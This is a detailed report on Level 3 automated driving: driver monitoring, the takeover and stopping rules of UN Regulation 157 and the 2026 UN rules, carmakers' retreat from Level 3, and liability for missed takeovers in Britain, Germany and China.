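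Breath and body sensors avoid some of these problems but have others. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (2021) points out that a breath test before the car starts cannot stop someone from drinking on the way. Another method checks the pulse for signs of alcohol but needs about five minutes of signal. An alcohol sensor in the cabin air might react to a drunk passenger, and none of these methods would necessarily reveal other drugs.

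Sleepiness is easier to detect. In *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, Lu used heart-rate monitors on real roads, and partial automation made little difference to the results. Given a random sleepy episode and a random alert one, the software would correctly identify the sleepy one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the time spent driving and whether it was day or night raised the figure to 88%. Part of that score therefore comes from knowing that people tend to be tired at night, which is little help in detecting a driver who falls asleep during the day.

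Even perfect eye tracking would miss some drivers who are not ready to take over. *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* used electrodes to measure brain responses and found that people paid less attention when automation did part of the driving. A camera cannot detect this directly, because a person may face the road with open eyes while thinking about work. Strong emotion can be just as hard to detect, and *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving* lists anger and frustration among the states that affect takeovers.

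### Detection does not supply a driver

When monitoring works, it detects that the driver can't take over, but the car still has no backup. Chimes and seat vibrations may rouse a drowsy driver for a while, but they can't make a drunk driver sober. Macek cites a 2025 study in which breaks improved driving only for a limited time, though the benefit lasted longer with caffeine. The car can request a takeover earlier, while a drowsy driver can still respond, or it can stop.

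Stopping also helps in cars that people drive by hand. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, sets rules for an optional risk mitigation function. If the car confirms that its driver has become unresponsive, the function can steer for a limited time and bring the car to a stop. The car warns the driver first, so someone who is only distracted can cancel, and it turns on the hazard lights. Without this function, nobody would be steering if the driver collapsed, so even a stop in the lane may be much better than no response.

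The benefit is difficult to measure in the field because, when the function works, there may be no crash for the police to record. Counting successes would require activation records from manufacturers and evidence of what was wrong with each driver. The records would also have to include false activations, because stopping a healthy driver on a motorway also creates a danger.

### Going home drunk or asleep

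A drunk person going home from a party is probably safer with a good automated system than driving by hand. The law has to weigh that benefit against the risk that allowing it would bring people onto the road who would otherwise have taken a taxi, in cars that may still require them to take over.

Level 3 automation needs a driver who can respond, which rules out both sleep and drunkenness. German law treats the person who activates such a system as the driver even while the car steers, so drink-driving law still applies. Many American states also punish being in "actual physical control" of a vehicle while drunk, which can cover a person who is not steering. Even if the law allowed drunk people to use a system approved only for motorways, they would still have to drive to the motorway by hand.

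A Level 4 system can carry a sleeping or drunk person because it performs the fallback itself. In a driverless taxi, that person is a passenger. A privately owned Level 4 car that works only on motorways still needs a driver at the exit, or has to stop there. In the *Potential of Napping* survey, 40% of responses favoured being woken beforehand and driving on without a stop. People who wanted to be woken before the end of the automated drive asked for an average of 7.7 minutes' notice. That would cover the three minutes when lane keeping is worst, but perhaps not all the grogginess.

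A drunk owner could not take over safely even with more notice, so the car would have to park and stay parked. If the car has a steering wheel, it also needs a way to stop the owner from switching off the automation and driving. The law may still treat an owner who can take the controls differently from a taxi passenger who cannot.

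## What does the car do when nobody answers its takeover request?

A Level 3 car travelling at full speed on a motorway may detect that its driver is asleep or unwell. If the driver doesn't respond to the takeover request, the car has to stop by itself. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane-keeping, sets out how it must do this. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States or China.

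The figures below come from the version of the regulation in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a vehicle-rules website's running list of amendments, summarises four later supplements. None of the summaries mentions a change to the timing or the braking limit.

### From the request to a standstill

For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point if nobody responds. For an unplanned event or a fault, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The United Nations text then requires the sequence below. The distances are for a hypothetical car that holds 130 kilometres per hour for ten seconds and then brakes as hard as the ordinary limit allows.

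| Time after the request | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A visual alert starts, with sound, vibration or both; built-in screens stop showing films and games | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning becomes stronger and includes something the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | The car starts its stopping manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 361 m |
| 19 s | The car is stationary | 524 m |

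At this speed, the car must therefore request a takeover at least 524 metres before the motorway ends. If the manufacturer chose gentler braking, at 2 metres per second squared, the minimum distance would be 687 metres.

During the first ten seconds the system keeps driving. It may slow down, but it must not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because traffic ahead has stopped. Below 20 kilometres per hour, a warning jolt of the brakes may also bring the car to a halt. If the car stops during this phase, its hazard lights must come on within five seconds.

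The regulation says the stopping manoeuvre can start no earlier than ten seconds after the request, but it sets no latest time. The request can also come well after the driver has become unavailable. If a driver dozes off just after showing signs of being awake, the car might not issue a request for 45 seconds. The hypothetical car would then travel about 2.1 kilometres from the moment the driver fell asleep until it stopped.

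Once the manoeuvre begins, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, though it may briefly brake harder to jolt the driver into responding. This limit gives the traffic behind more time to react, and it is below the 5 metres per second squared at which the regulation classes braking as an emergency manoeuvre.

### Drivers who respond late

The driver can still take over while the car is stopping. Under the United Nations rules, the system switches off if the driver takes hold of the steering wheel in response and the system confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. It also switches off if the driver steers firmly enough, or brakes or accelerates while holding the wheel. A sleeping driver's hand resting on the wheel should not be enough to switch it off. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel can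 slow the car further, but the system continues to steer.

These conditions protect against an accidental switch-off, but they don't ensure that a late takeover is safe. People who had been napping in a simulator took an average of 16.4 seconds to take over after the alarm. By then, the example car would have braked for 6.4 seconds and slowed to 38 kilometres per hour. A groggy driver would take control of a slow car in fast traffic, when it might be safer to let the car finish stopping.

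After the car stops, the system switches itself off. The hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off by hand. The car is not allowed to move again without manual input, so it stays where it is if the driver remains unconscious. The driver cannot reactivate the system until the car has been restarted.

### Where the car stops

Regulation 157 requires the car to stop where it can reduce the risk most "under the given circumstances", which include the traffic, the weather and any system failure. Possible places include a hard shoulder, an emergency lane, the slowest lane of traffic and the car's own lane. A car that can change lanes should do so if that gets it to a safer place. Otherwise, it stops in its own lane. If the lane markings have disappeared, it follows a suitable path based on the road and the surrounding traffic.

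The original regulation limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour. The current United Nations text allows up to 130, but any system that operates above 60 must be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre. It must normally wait at least three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes, but it can do so sooner if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end. The indicators replace the hazard lights during the lane change, so that drivers behind can see where the car is going.

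The rules let the car disturb other traffic more during a stopping manoeuvre than in an ordinary lane change. It may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 metres per second squared, compared with 3 when overtaking. If the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane, the minimum gap it must leave the approaching vehicle also falls, from the distance covered in one second to that covered in half a second. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop partly in the traffic lane.

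A car that can change lanes may still be unable to reach the shoulder, either because the adjacent lane is full or because the collision or fault that caused the problem has damaged a sensor. The regulation requires the ability to change lanes but does not guarantee that the car will get out of traffic.

### When the car need not wait

The ten-second minimum does not apply to severe failures. The United Nations rules distinguish two kinds:

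- A severe vehicle failure, such as a burst tyre, would also affect someone driving by hand.
- A severe system failure affects only the automated driving, but makes it unsafe to continue. The failure of an electronic control unit could qualify. The loss of a single sensor does not, unless something else also makes the system unsafe.

In either case the car may also brake at more than 4 metres per second squared. It does not have to stop immediately. If the remaining equipment can hold the lane for ten seconds, waiting may give the driver a chance to take over, and the system must still aim to make a safe handover possible. Manufacturers must declare in advance which failures will make the car stop at once.

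These exceptions are sensible because a system that is losing its ability to steer should not wait ten seconds at full speed for a person to respond. But they also make the sequence in the table least certain after the worst faults. The regulation allows that a system with a severe failure may no longer meet its requirements.

### The danger of stopping in traffic

A car that has stopped in a traffic lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it. An attentive driver who takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 150 metres to stop from 130 kilometres per hour and 42 metres from 60 kilometres per hour. The danger therefore depends heavily on traffic speed, and a car that stops in a slow queue may be little more dangerous than the queue itself.

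Hazard lights help only if the driver behind can see them. At 130 kilometres per hour, a driver following a 5-metre-long van with a two-second gap is 72 metres behind it. If the van swerves around a stationary car 30 metres before reaching it, the driver behind first sees the car from 107 metres away. Braking alone would reduce the speed at impact only to about 82 kilometres per hour, so the driver would have to find a free lane to avoid a crash.

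Drivers can also hit an obstacle in plain view, as the Autopilot crashes into emergency vehicles showed, although those drivers may have been paying less attention than people driving by hand. Those crashes don't show how often a car that stops in its lane would be hit.

If the driver is unconscious and the system is failing, stopping in the lane may be less dangerous than continuing to drive or anything else the car can do. However, an occupant who cannot get out is still exposed to traffic until help arrives.

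### Failure mitigation at Level 3

J3016 has a separate term, failure mitigation strategy, for a stop after the user fails to respond. In SAE International's Level 3 illustration, the vehicle carries out this strategy, "such as stop-in-lane", if the fallback-ready user does not perform the fallback. In the corresponding Level 4 illustration, the system reaches a minimal risk condition after a more serious problem, a complete power failure.

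Both cars may end up stationary with their hazard lights flashing, but only the Level 4 car is designed to find a safe place to stop without anyone's help. The Level 3 car relies on a person to do that, and its failure mitigation limits the harm if the person does not act. A passenger who cannot drive therefore needs a Level 4 car, even if a Level 3 car would usually stop too.

Other documents draw this distinction less clearly. UN Regulation 157 calls the stop after an unanswered request a "minimum risk manoeuvre", even though the systems it covers rely on a driver. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in a European glossary, lists a driver's failure to respond as one reason to bring a car to a minimal risk condition. ISO 23793-1 (2024), a standard covering Levels 3 to 5, classes stops in the traffic lane and on the shoulder as manoeuvres towards that condition.

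### Does any stop count as minimal risk?

Bryant Walker Smith, an American legal scholar, argued in a 2022 article for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that J3016's definition has the same problem. J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the type and extent of the system's failure. Suppose a Level 3 system can stop the car only in its current lane. If a minimal risk condition is whatever the system can achieve, stopping in the lane counts as one, and the system reaches it every time. But a system that reliably reaches a minimal risk condition without a person is Level 4. Every Level 3 system that reliably stops would therefore be Level 4, and Level 3 would no longer exist.

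That result is absurd, because a car that stops when its driver does not respond, but does not consistently move to the shoulder, has long been the standard example of Level 3. Walker Smith's solution is to define two conditions instead of one:

- The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach, given the limits of the automated driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings.
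- The expected minimal risk condition is the state the car should reach, given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings only. Weaknesses in the automated driving system do not lower the standard.

Walker Smith applies the two definitions to three Level 4 cars that stop in a traffic lane, turn on their hazard lights and call for help.

| What has happened | Why the car does not reach the shoulder | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
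|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The car may be physically unable to get there | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash blocks a narrow road | No vehicle could get there safely | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors | The system cannot tell whether the way is clear | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

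After the deer strike, the car can still move and the shoulder is still available, so the automated driving system has failed, even if stopping in the lane was the best choice it had left. A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, but unlike a person, a car can be built with spare sensors.

Walker Smith does not treat every such failure as proof of bad engineering or of a wrong Level 4 label, because safety engineering accepts that parts sometimes fail. Under his proposal, however, a poor design does not lower the standard the car must meet. For example, a car without an adequate backup power supply is less able to reach the right stopping place if it loses its main supply, but it is still expected to stop there. The expected condition is also the same at every level, so the difference between Levels 3 and 4 becomes who must achieve it, the person at Level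 3 or the system at Level 4.

### Where the system ends and the car begins

The proposal depends on separating the automated driving system from the rest of the vehicle, which Walker Smith admits is difficult in theory and in practice. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. One possible test is whether an ordinary car would have the same part, but that test is harder to use when engineers design the whole vehicle around automation. But he argues that J3016 already draws such a line by defining failure mitigation as a function of the vehicle, not of the automated driving system. SAE International does treat the two as separate actors, though it accepts that they may share hardware and software.

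A practical test in Regulation 157 is whether a fault would also affect manual driving. A broken driveshaft would, but a lost automation sensor would not, which matches Walker Smith's treatment of both cases. The test works less well for a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, because nobody can drive it by hand. Engineers would have to imagine a manual version of the car and work out what it could still do with the same fault.

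This difficulty affects borderline components more than the main argument. A definition that allows any stop can't distinguish a car that needs a person from one that doesn't. Regulation 157 is closer to the attainable condition, because it includes system failures among the circumstances that limit where a car can stop. That is acceptable for a system approved on the assumption that there is a driver, but it would be a weak standard for a car with nobody in the driver's seat.

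### The UN's 2026 rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. The rules take two parallel forms. The first is a global technical regulation, which countries incorporate into their own law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text, or give written notice if it cannot. The second is UN Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles as covered by its draft.

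Regulation 185 is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, and it would take effect the day it is adopted. UN News had reported that the new rules would enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice is the better authority for Regulation 185.

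The new rules divide automated driving features by whether they need a person as backup. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a supplier's guide to the regulation, an ADSF-1 feature requires a fallback user who takes over on request, and an ADSF-2 feature does not. This roughly matches the division between Level 3 and Levels 4 and 5. A vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still have a steering wheel and a person who sometimes drives.

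Regulation 157 will remain alongside the new rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes an exemption for lane-keeping systems already approved under the new regulation, so a manufacturer would not need approval under both.

### What is a mitigated risk condition?

The 2026 rules replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* records a related edit to an annex of the global regulation, from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is a weaker term than "minimal" because it means that risk has been reduced, but not necessarily as far as possible.

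The rules also leave the choice of stopping place fairly open. According to draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they set when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how or where. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. It might stop in its own lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking space, for example, and might leave the motorway first. This flexibility suits cars with very different faults, but it does not provide the minimum standard that Walker Smith wanted.

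SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed making the guidance stricter by clarifying that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving the design domain. Four days later, a separate proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), recommended removing an explanation of how the two kinds' fallbacks might differ, because the UN's expert group had not fully explored the question.

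Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report cases in which the system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it should. But as SAE's *ADS* (2026) points out, this requirement doesn't cover cases in which the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place, and it doesn't define an unsafe place. If a fault made a fleet of robotaxis stop repeatedly in fast lanes, each stop could count as a success, even though together they would reveal a dangerous pattern.

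The guidance may settle some of these questions. It could be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

### Checking that the person is ready

An ADSF-1 feature must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over control. If the user is unavailable or does not respond, the car must move to a mitigated risk condition, according to AUTOCRYPT. The check guards against the automation switching off because somebody touched the wheel, while that person still believes it is driving.

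Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, want to make this process more precise. GlobalAutoRegs summarises the changes they proposed in October 2026:

- If the time for a handover runs out and the user is not suitably engaged, the system would have to cancel the handover and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition.
- If the user started the handover, the system could instead resume driving.
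- The system would give up control gradually, and could take more of it back if the car began to respond unsafely.
- A suitably engaged user would have to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover. Touching the steering wheel would no longer be a requirement, and looking at several relevant areas, instead of just one, would count.

The last change makes sense because a driver taking over properly may need to check a mirror. Requiring an appropriate response is also stricter than requiring open eyes and a hand on the wheel. A drunk driver could still pass by managing the first few seconds well.

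Another proposal from the group covers privately owned cars that can drive without a backup. It would let an ADSF-2 system begin a handover only if it assessed the user as available to drive. Its sponsors worried that manufacturers could read the existing text as requiring the system to start switching off whenever the user asked. Under the clarified wording, a car taking its sleepy owner home would not have to hand over control just because the owner pressed a button.

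The British government submitted its own list of unresolved questions about mitigated risk conditions, including how to define them, how to assess their risk and what the system must do afterwards. These proposals and questions are for the next phase of work and are not yet part of the rules.

### China's mandatory standard

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 4 August 2026 and plans to apply it from 1 July 2027. According to the Beijing Business Today article *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), the standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in passenger and goods vehicles, but not automated parking. A Level 3 system must monitor whether the driver is able to take over. The standard also specifies what must trigger the minimal risk strategy, China's term for the automated response that reduces risk, and how the system must carry it out.

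How much this monitoring adds to the availability check in Regulation 157 will depend on what counts in the tests as evidence that a driver can take over.

China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the country's rules built on the draft UN global regulation but added more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The approval process combines an inspection of the manufacturer's safety management, a review of the product's safety file and confirmatory tests. An independent testing body will carry out those tests in simulation, on test tracks and on roads, 蔺 reports. Manufacturers must also explain to users the car's level of automation, its limits and when the user's role changes.

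## Should cars that rely on a human fallback be sold, and who is liable when it fails?

In 2026 some carmakers withdrew their Level 3 systems while others prepared to launch their first. Supporters and critics of Level 3 largely agree that most people take over in time and a few do not. They disagree about whether this backup is good enough for the cars to be sold and whether the alternatives are safer.

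### The case for Level 3

Drivers are allowed to stop watching the road in a Level 3 car, but not in a Level 2 car. Someone who spends half an hour in motorway jams on each of 220 working days would gain 110 hours a year for reading or answering email.

Selling the system only for narrow conditions also makes the takeover problem easier. In the United States, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot worked only up to 64 kilometres per hour. From that speed, a car braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 40 metres. If the user has fallen asleep in a traffic jam, the car stops in a queue of other stationary cars. The most worrying calculations about missed takeovers assume motorway speeds.

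Level 3 can also shift responsibility to the company that designed the system. In *热点回应丨自动驾驶写入法律意味着什么* (崔, 2026), Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, said this puts pressure on the party with more control over the system and more information about it. He warned that a liability rule does not make cars safer by itself. Another academic in the article, Li Wenlong, expects carmakers to respond by turning traffic rules into test scenarios and conditions for releasing software. The advocacy director of the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, similarly argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026) that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving.

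Finally, Level 3 gives manufacturers the experience they need for Level 4. A Level 3 car already has to brake for sudden hazards, recognise the limits of its design domain and keep steering after many kinds of fault. Its maker can improve these abilities in customers' cars while a person covers the cases the car handles badly.

An invented example shows how much the human fallback can contribute. Suppose a fleet issues 100,000 takeover requests on trips that cannot continue. Users answer 98.9% of them and always reach a safe place. In the remaining 1,100 cases, the car reaches the shoulder by itself 90% of the time, so 110 cars stop in traffic, compared with 10,000 if there were no users to take over. To do as well without users, the car would have to reach the shoulder 99.89% of the time. Relying on users saves the manufacturer from paying for that last improvement, which is the most expensive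 part of the engineering.

### The case against

Critics reply that a Level 3 car needs its user when the user is least prepared. The user may have had nothing to do for a long time, or may have just woken up.

Even some supporters of Level 3 doubt that users will respond reliably. Hu Yanping of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics welcomes China's plans to hold manufacturers responsible, but writes in *21评论丨自动驾驶入法，中国汽车进入“L3时刻* (胡, 2026) that users often cannot react when a system hands back control in an emergency, so they should not rely on it completely or keep their hands off the wheel throughout. A driver who followed that advice would lose most of what Level 3 offers. A Level 3 system that follows UN Regulation 157 should brake for the emergency itself, so Hu's warning applies mainly to systems that do not meet the regulation or that fail without detecting it.

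The other main objection is that a safe Level 3 car is already close to Level 4, because it must be able to reach a safe place when the user does not respond. A car that can always do this does not need the user for safety, so the user could sleep. Otherwise, some missed takeovers will end with the car stopped in a fast lane.

Stated that starkly, the objection ignores cars that can usually reach safety on their own but sometimes need the user. A car that reaches the shoulder nine times out of ten is some way from Level 4, and in the hypothetical fleet the user made a large difference. But that result assumed that only 1.1% of users failed to respond. If 10% failed because they were asleep or engrossed in a film, 1,000 cars would stop in traffic instead of 110. The road studies so far are too small to show which failure rate is more realistic.

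The case for selling Level 3 cars is strongest for use in slow motorway queues, where a missed takeover does little harm. It is much weaker at 130 kilometres per hour, because safety then depends mostly on the car's own ability to reach a safe place.

### Google's commuters

Google faced this choice early. According to its October 2015 monthly report on the self-driving car project, the company lent automated Lexus cars in autumn 2012 to employees who volunteered from outside the project team. They used the cars for the motorway part of their commute. Google told them to pay attention the whole time and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that cameras were recording them.

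The volunteers found their commutes less tiring, but they soon stopped supervising the cars. While travelling at 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. Google considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to develop cars that could complete a journey without human intervention.

The report is Google's short account of its own decision, and it omits the number of volunteers who misbehaved. Google also did not test Level 3 as SAE now defines it, because the volunteers were supposed to watch the road. Those who misbehaved failed to do the job of a Level 2 driver.

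### Is supervised Level 2 safer?

Some defenders of Level 2 argue that it avoids the takeover problem because the driver never stops watching the road. This argument has some support, since Zhang and colleagues found that takeovers were somewhat faster at Level 2. A camera can also warn a Level 2 driver who looks away, which a Level 3 driver is allowed to do.

But Level 2 relies on the human even more, because the driver must also catch, without an alert, every hazard the system misses. Most drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA examined failed to do so in time.

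Whether supervision helps depends on how much less alert the automation makes the driver. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a driver working alone misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a Level 2 system misses 1 in 100. If the driver stays just as alert and the two fail independently, both miss only 1 hazard in 100,000. If the driver becomes less alert and misses a fifth of the hazards that the system misses, both miss 1 in 500, which is worse than the driver alone. It is therefore not enough to count the driver and the system as two layers of protection.

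The FIA also warns that people can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention, though it says that drivers who distrust assistance and turn it off lose its safety benefits. No evidence settles whether Level 2 or Level 3 leads to fewer crashes on the same roads. The argument that Level 2 is safer because it keeps the human involved depends on drivers staying attentive, which is in doubt.

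### The manufacturers divide

Mercedes-Benz won German approval for Drive Pilot in late 2021 and introduced it in Nevada and California in 2023. Neither the S-Class unveiled in January 2026 nor the revised EQS offers the system, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), which reports on a press round table with Jörg Burzer, the company's chief technology officer. Burzer said that being first with a technology does not mean meeting customers' needs. 深蓝财经's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶推进太超前，将绕过L3直攻L4* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that launches too early sometimes has to relearn what customers want. Mercedes now plans to concentrate on advanced Level 2 and later go straight to Level 4, which Burzer does not expect in series production until after 2030.

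Drive Pilot's limited use was a large part of the problem. It needed a congested motorway, daylight, good weather and a detailed digital map. The 64 km/h limit that both outlets give applied in the United States; in Germany, Mercedes had obtained approval for 95 km/h in December 2024. 快科技 reports a price of €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the United States. At the US price, the commuter with 110 hours of jams would pay about $23 per hour of automated driving if the system worked in all of them. If darkness, rain and unmapped roads ruled out four-fifths of that time, that would rise to about $114.

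*BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW has left its Level 3 system out of the revised 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is still developing it. *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that the company plans to extend Level 2 to city streets in 2027, with help at junctions and roundabouts. Drivers will therefore have to supervise the automation where hazards appear at short notice.

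Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, never sold its version. It announced in February 2025 that the system was ready to deploy, then shelved it because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, according to an earlier 快科技 article, which relied on other news reports. Stellantis says the technology remains available. Tessier (2026) reports in *Stellantis et Wayve* that the group's chief executive now hopes a partnership with Wayve, a British developer of driving software, will make enhanced Level 2 cheaper and quicker to develop.

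None of the three companies has said it retreated because takeovers are unsafe, so their retreat does not prove that they are. Safety may still have contributed indirectly, because a company that accepts responsibility while the user looks away must pay for duplicate equipment and for testing rare situations. 快科技 lists those costs and the legal risk among the disadvantages of Level 3. Limiting the system to slow traffic reduces the danger, but it also makes the system less attractive to customers.

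China is moving the other way. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 electric cars, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand (*Volkswagen beginnt mit der Erprobung von autonomem Fahren der Stufe 3*, 2026). One is for congested roads and the other for fast roads, and both may operate only in designated parts of Chongqing and Beijing, according to 武 (2026), in *自动驾驶首次被写入法律，车企承担激活状态下违法责任*. The ministry limited the Changan to 50 kilometres per hour and the Arcfox to 80. A second batch of approvals is under way, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026).

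In October 2026, Volkswagen obtained a permit to test Level 3 on public roads in Hefei. Ralf Brandstätter, who runs the group's Chinese business, called it "the next step on our road to Level 3 readiness" in People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). The company aims to deliver the technology in the second half of 2027, according to China Daily's *VW targets rollout of L3 capabilities in China in 2027* (2026).

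The split is only partial. The Chinese approvals are for pilot programs at speeds no higher than Drive Pilot's, Volkswagen is still testing, and BMW has not given up. Level 2 dominates in China too, with a 70.5% share of passenger cars in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Liability around a takeover request

When people say that Level 3 makes the manufacturer responsible, they may mean that it must answer for a traffic offence, compensate the injured, or bear the final cost if the product was defective. British, German and Chinese rules assign these responsibilities differently, and a takeover request changes who holds them.

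Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of user-in-charge, a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so because an authorised automated feature is engaged. The user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself but must still be fit to drive. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's driving. As of June 2025, the government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

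Under Germany's 2017 amendment to its road traffic act, the user remains the driver even while the system is driving. The driver may turn away from the traffic but must remain alert enough to take over without undue delay, on request or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation.

China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law had its first reading in August 2026. The legislature invited comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated driving function is active, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible unless it could prove that the violation was unrelated to the function.

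| Stage | Britain | Germany | China (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | User immune from prosecution for the car's driving | User is the driver, but may look away | Maker or importer answers for violations |
| From the request to the deadline | Immunity continues | User must take over without undue delay | Not settled |
| After a takeover | User is the driver | User is the driver | User is the driver of an ordinary car |
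| Deadline passes with no takeover | Immunity ends anyway | User is in breach of duty | Not settled |

The gap in the draft worries some lawyers who have studied it. Zheng Fei of China University of Political Science and Law says in *自动驾驶将正式入法* (安, 2026) that the draft doesn't specify how long a person has to take over or what counts as doing so properly. A danger might arise while the system is driving but cause a crash just after the person takes the wheel. In Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving*, an industry expert says the draft also doesn't specify what happens if the system switches off moments before a crash.

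The draft's rule on manufacturer responsibility concerns traffic violations, so Yicai Global overstates it by describing the manufacturer as responsible for accidents. Zheng, who advised the government on the provisions, says in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that they do not fully deal with compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

### One sleeping user under three laws

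Suppose a Level 3 car is on a motorway at night and its user is asleep. The car issues a takeover request, but the user doesn't respond. After ten seconds the car begins to brake. It stops in its lane with the hazard lights on and, as UN Regulation 157 requires, switches the system off. Half a minute later a van runs into it, injuring the van's driver and the car's user. A court might find that the van's driver should have seen the car, which would reduce that driver's compensation under all three legal systems.

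In Britain, the van's driver can claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 without proving that anyone was at fault. The insurer might object that the car was no longer driving itself when the van hit it, although the automated stop had put it there. If that claim failed, the van's driver could bring an ordinary negligence claim against the user for sleeping. The user can also claim for their own injuries, with a deduction for their share of the blame. Their immunity ended when the time for taking over ran out, so they could be prosecuted over where the car stopped. The insurer can try to recover its money from the manufacturer if the car was defective, for example because it should have detected that the user was asleep. The regulator can investigate the same failure.

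In Germany, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is the first to be held liable, even if they were not at fault. The user is also liable as the driver unless they can show that they were not at fault, which would be hard for somebody who slept through a takeover request. The same motor insurance normally covers both. When an automated system was in use, the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is capped at €10 million, twice the usual amount. The manufacturer pays only if the injured person or the insurer can establish a defect or a breach of the manufacturer's duties. A car that stopped exactly as Regulation 157 allows might have no defect. The user could also be prosecuted for negligently causing injury.

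German law therefore gives the owner of a Level 3 car much less protection than the phrase "the maker is responsible" suggests. A manufacturer can promise more protection, and 快科技 writes that Mercedes accepted full responsibility for crashes with Drive Pilot engaged. But a promise to cover the system's faults would not necessarily cover a user who slept through a takeover request.

Under the Chinese draft, liability may depend on whether the moment that counts is the stop or the collision half a minute later, which the draft does not specify. If stopping in the lane was a traffic violation, it happened while the function was active, so the manufacturer would have to answer for it or prove that the function was not to blame. Ji Xuehong, who researches the car industry at North China University of Technology, told 刘 (2026), in *《道交法修订草案》首次明确“自动驾驶激活状态下违法由车企处理*, that a manufacturer could use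 the car's data to show that the driver had failed to take over. By the time of the collision the function was off, and the draft treats a car with the function off as an ordinary car with an ordinary driver.

Compulsory insurance would pay the van's driver first. The drivers would then share the remaining loss according to fault under existing law, but the draft does not explain how to count a fault in the automation. Liability is clearer for cars in the current pilots. According to 武, 2023 rules make the organisation using the vehicle mainly responsible for accidents and require at least 5 million yuan of liability cover.

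Zhang Li, a colleague of Zheng's, told 安 that the law should require cars to monitor the user during Level 3 driving, and to slow down or pull over if the user falls asleep. He said the law should also impose duties on users, since some may get around the system's safeguards.

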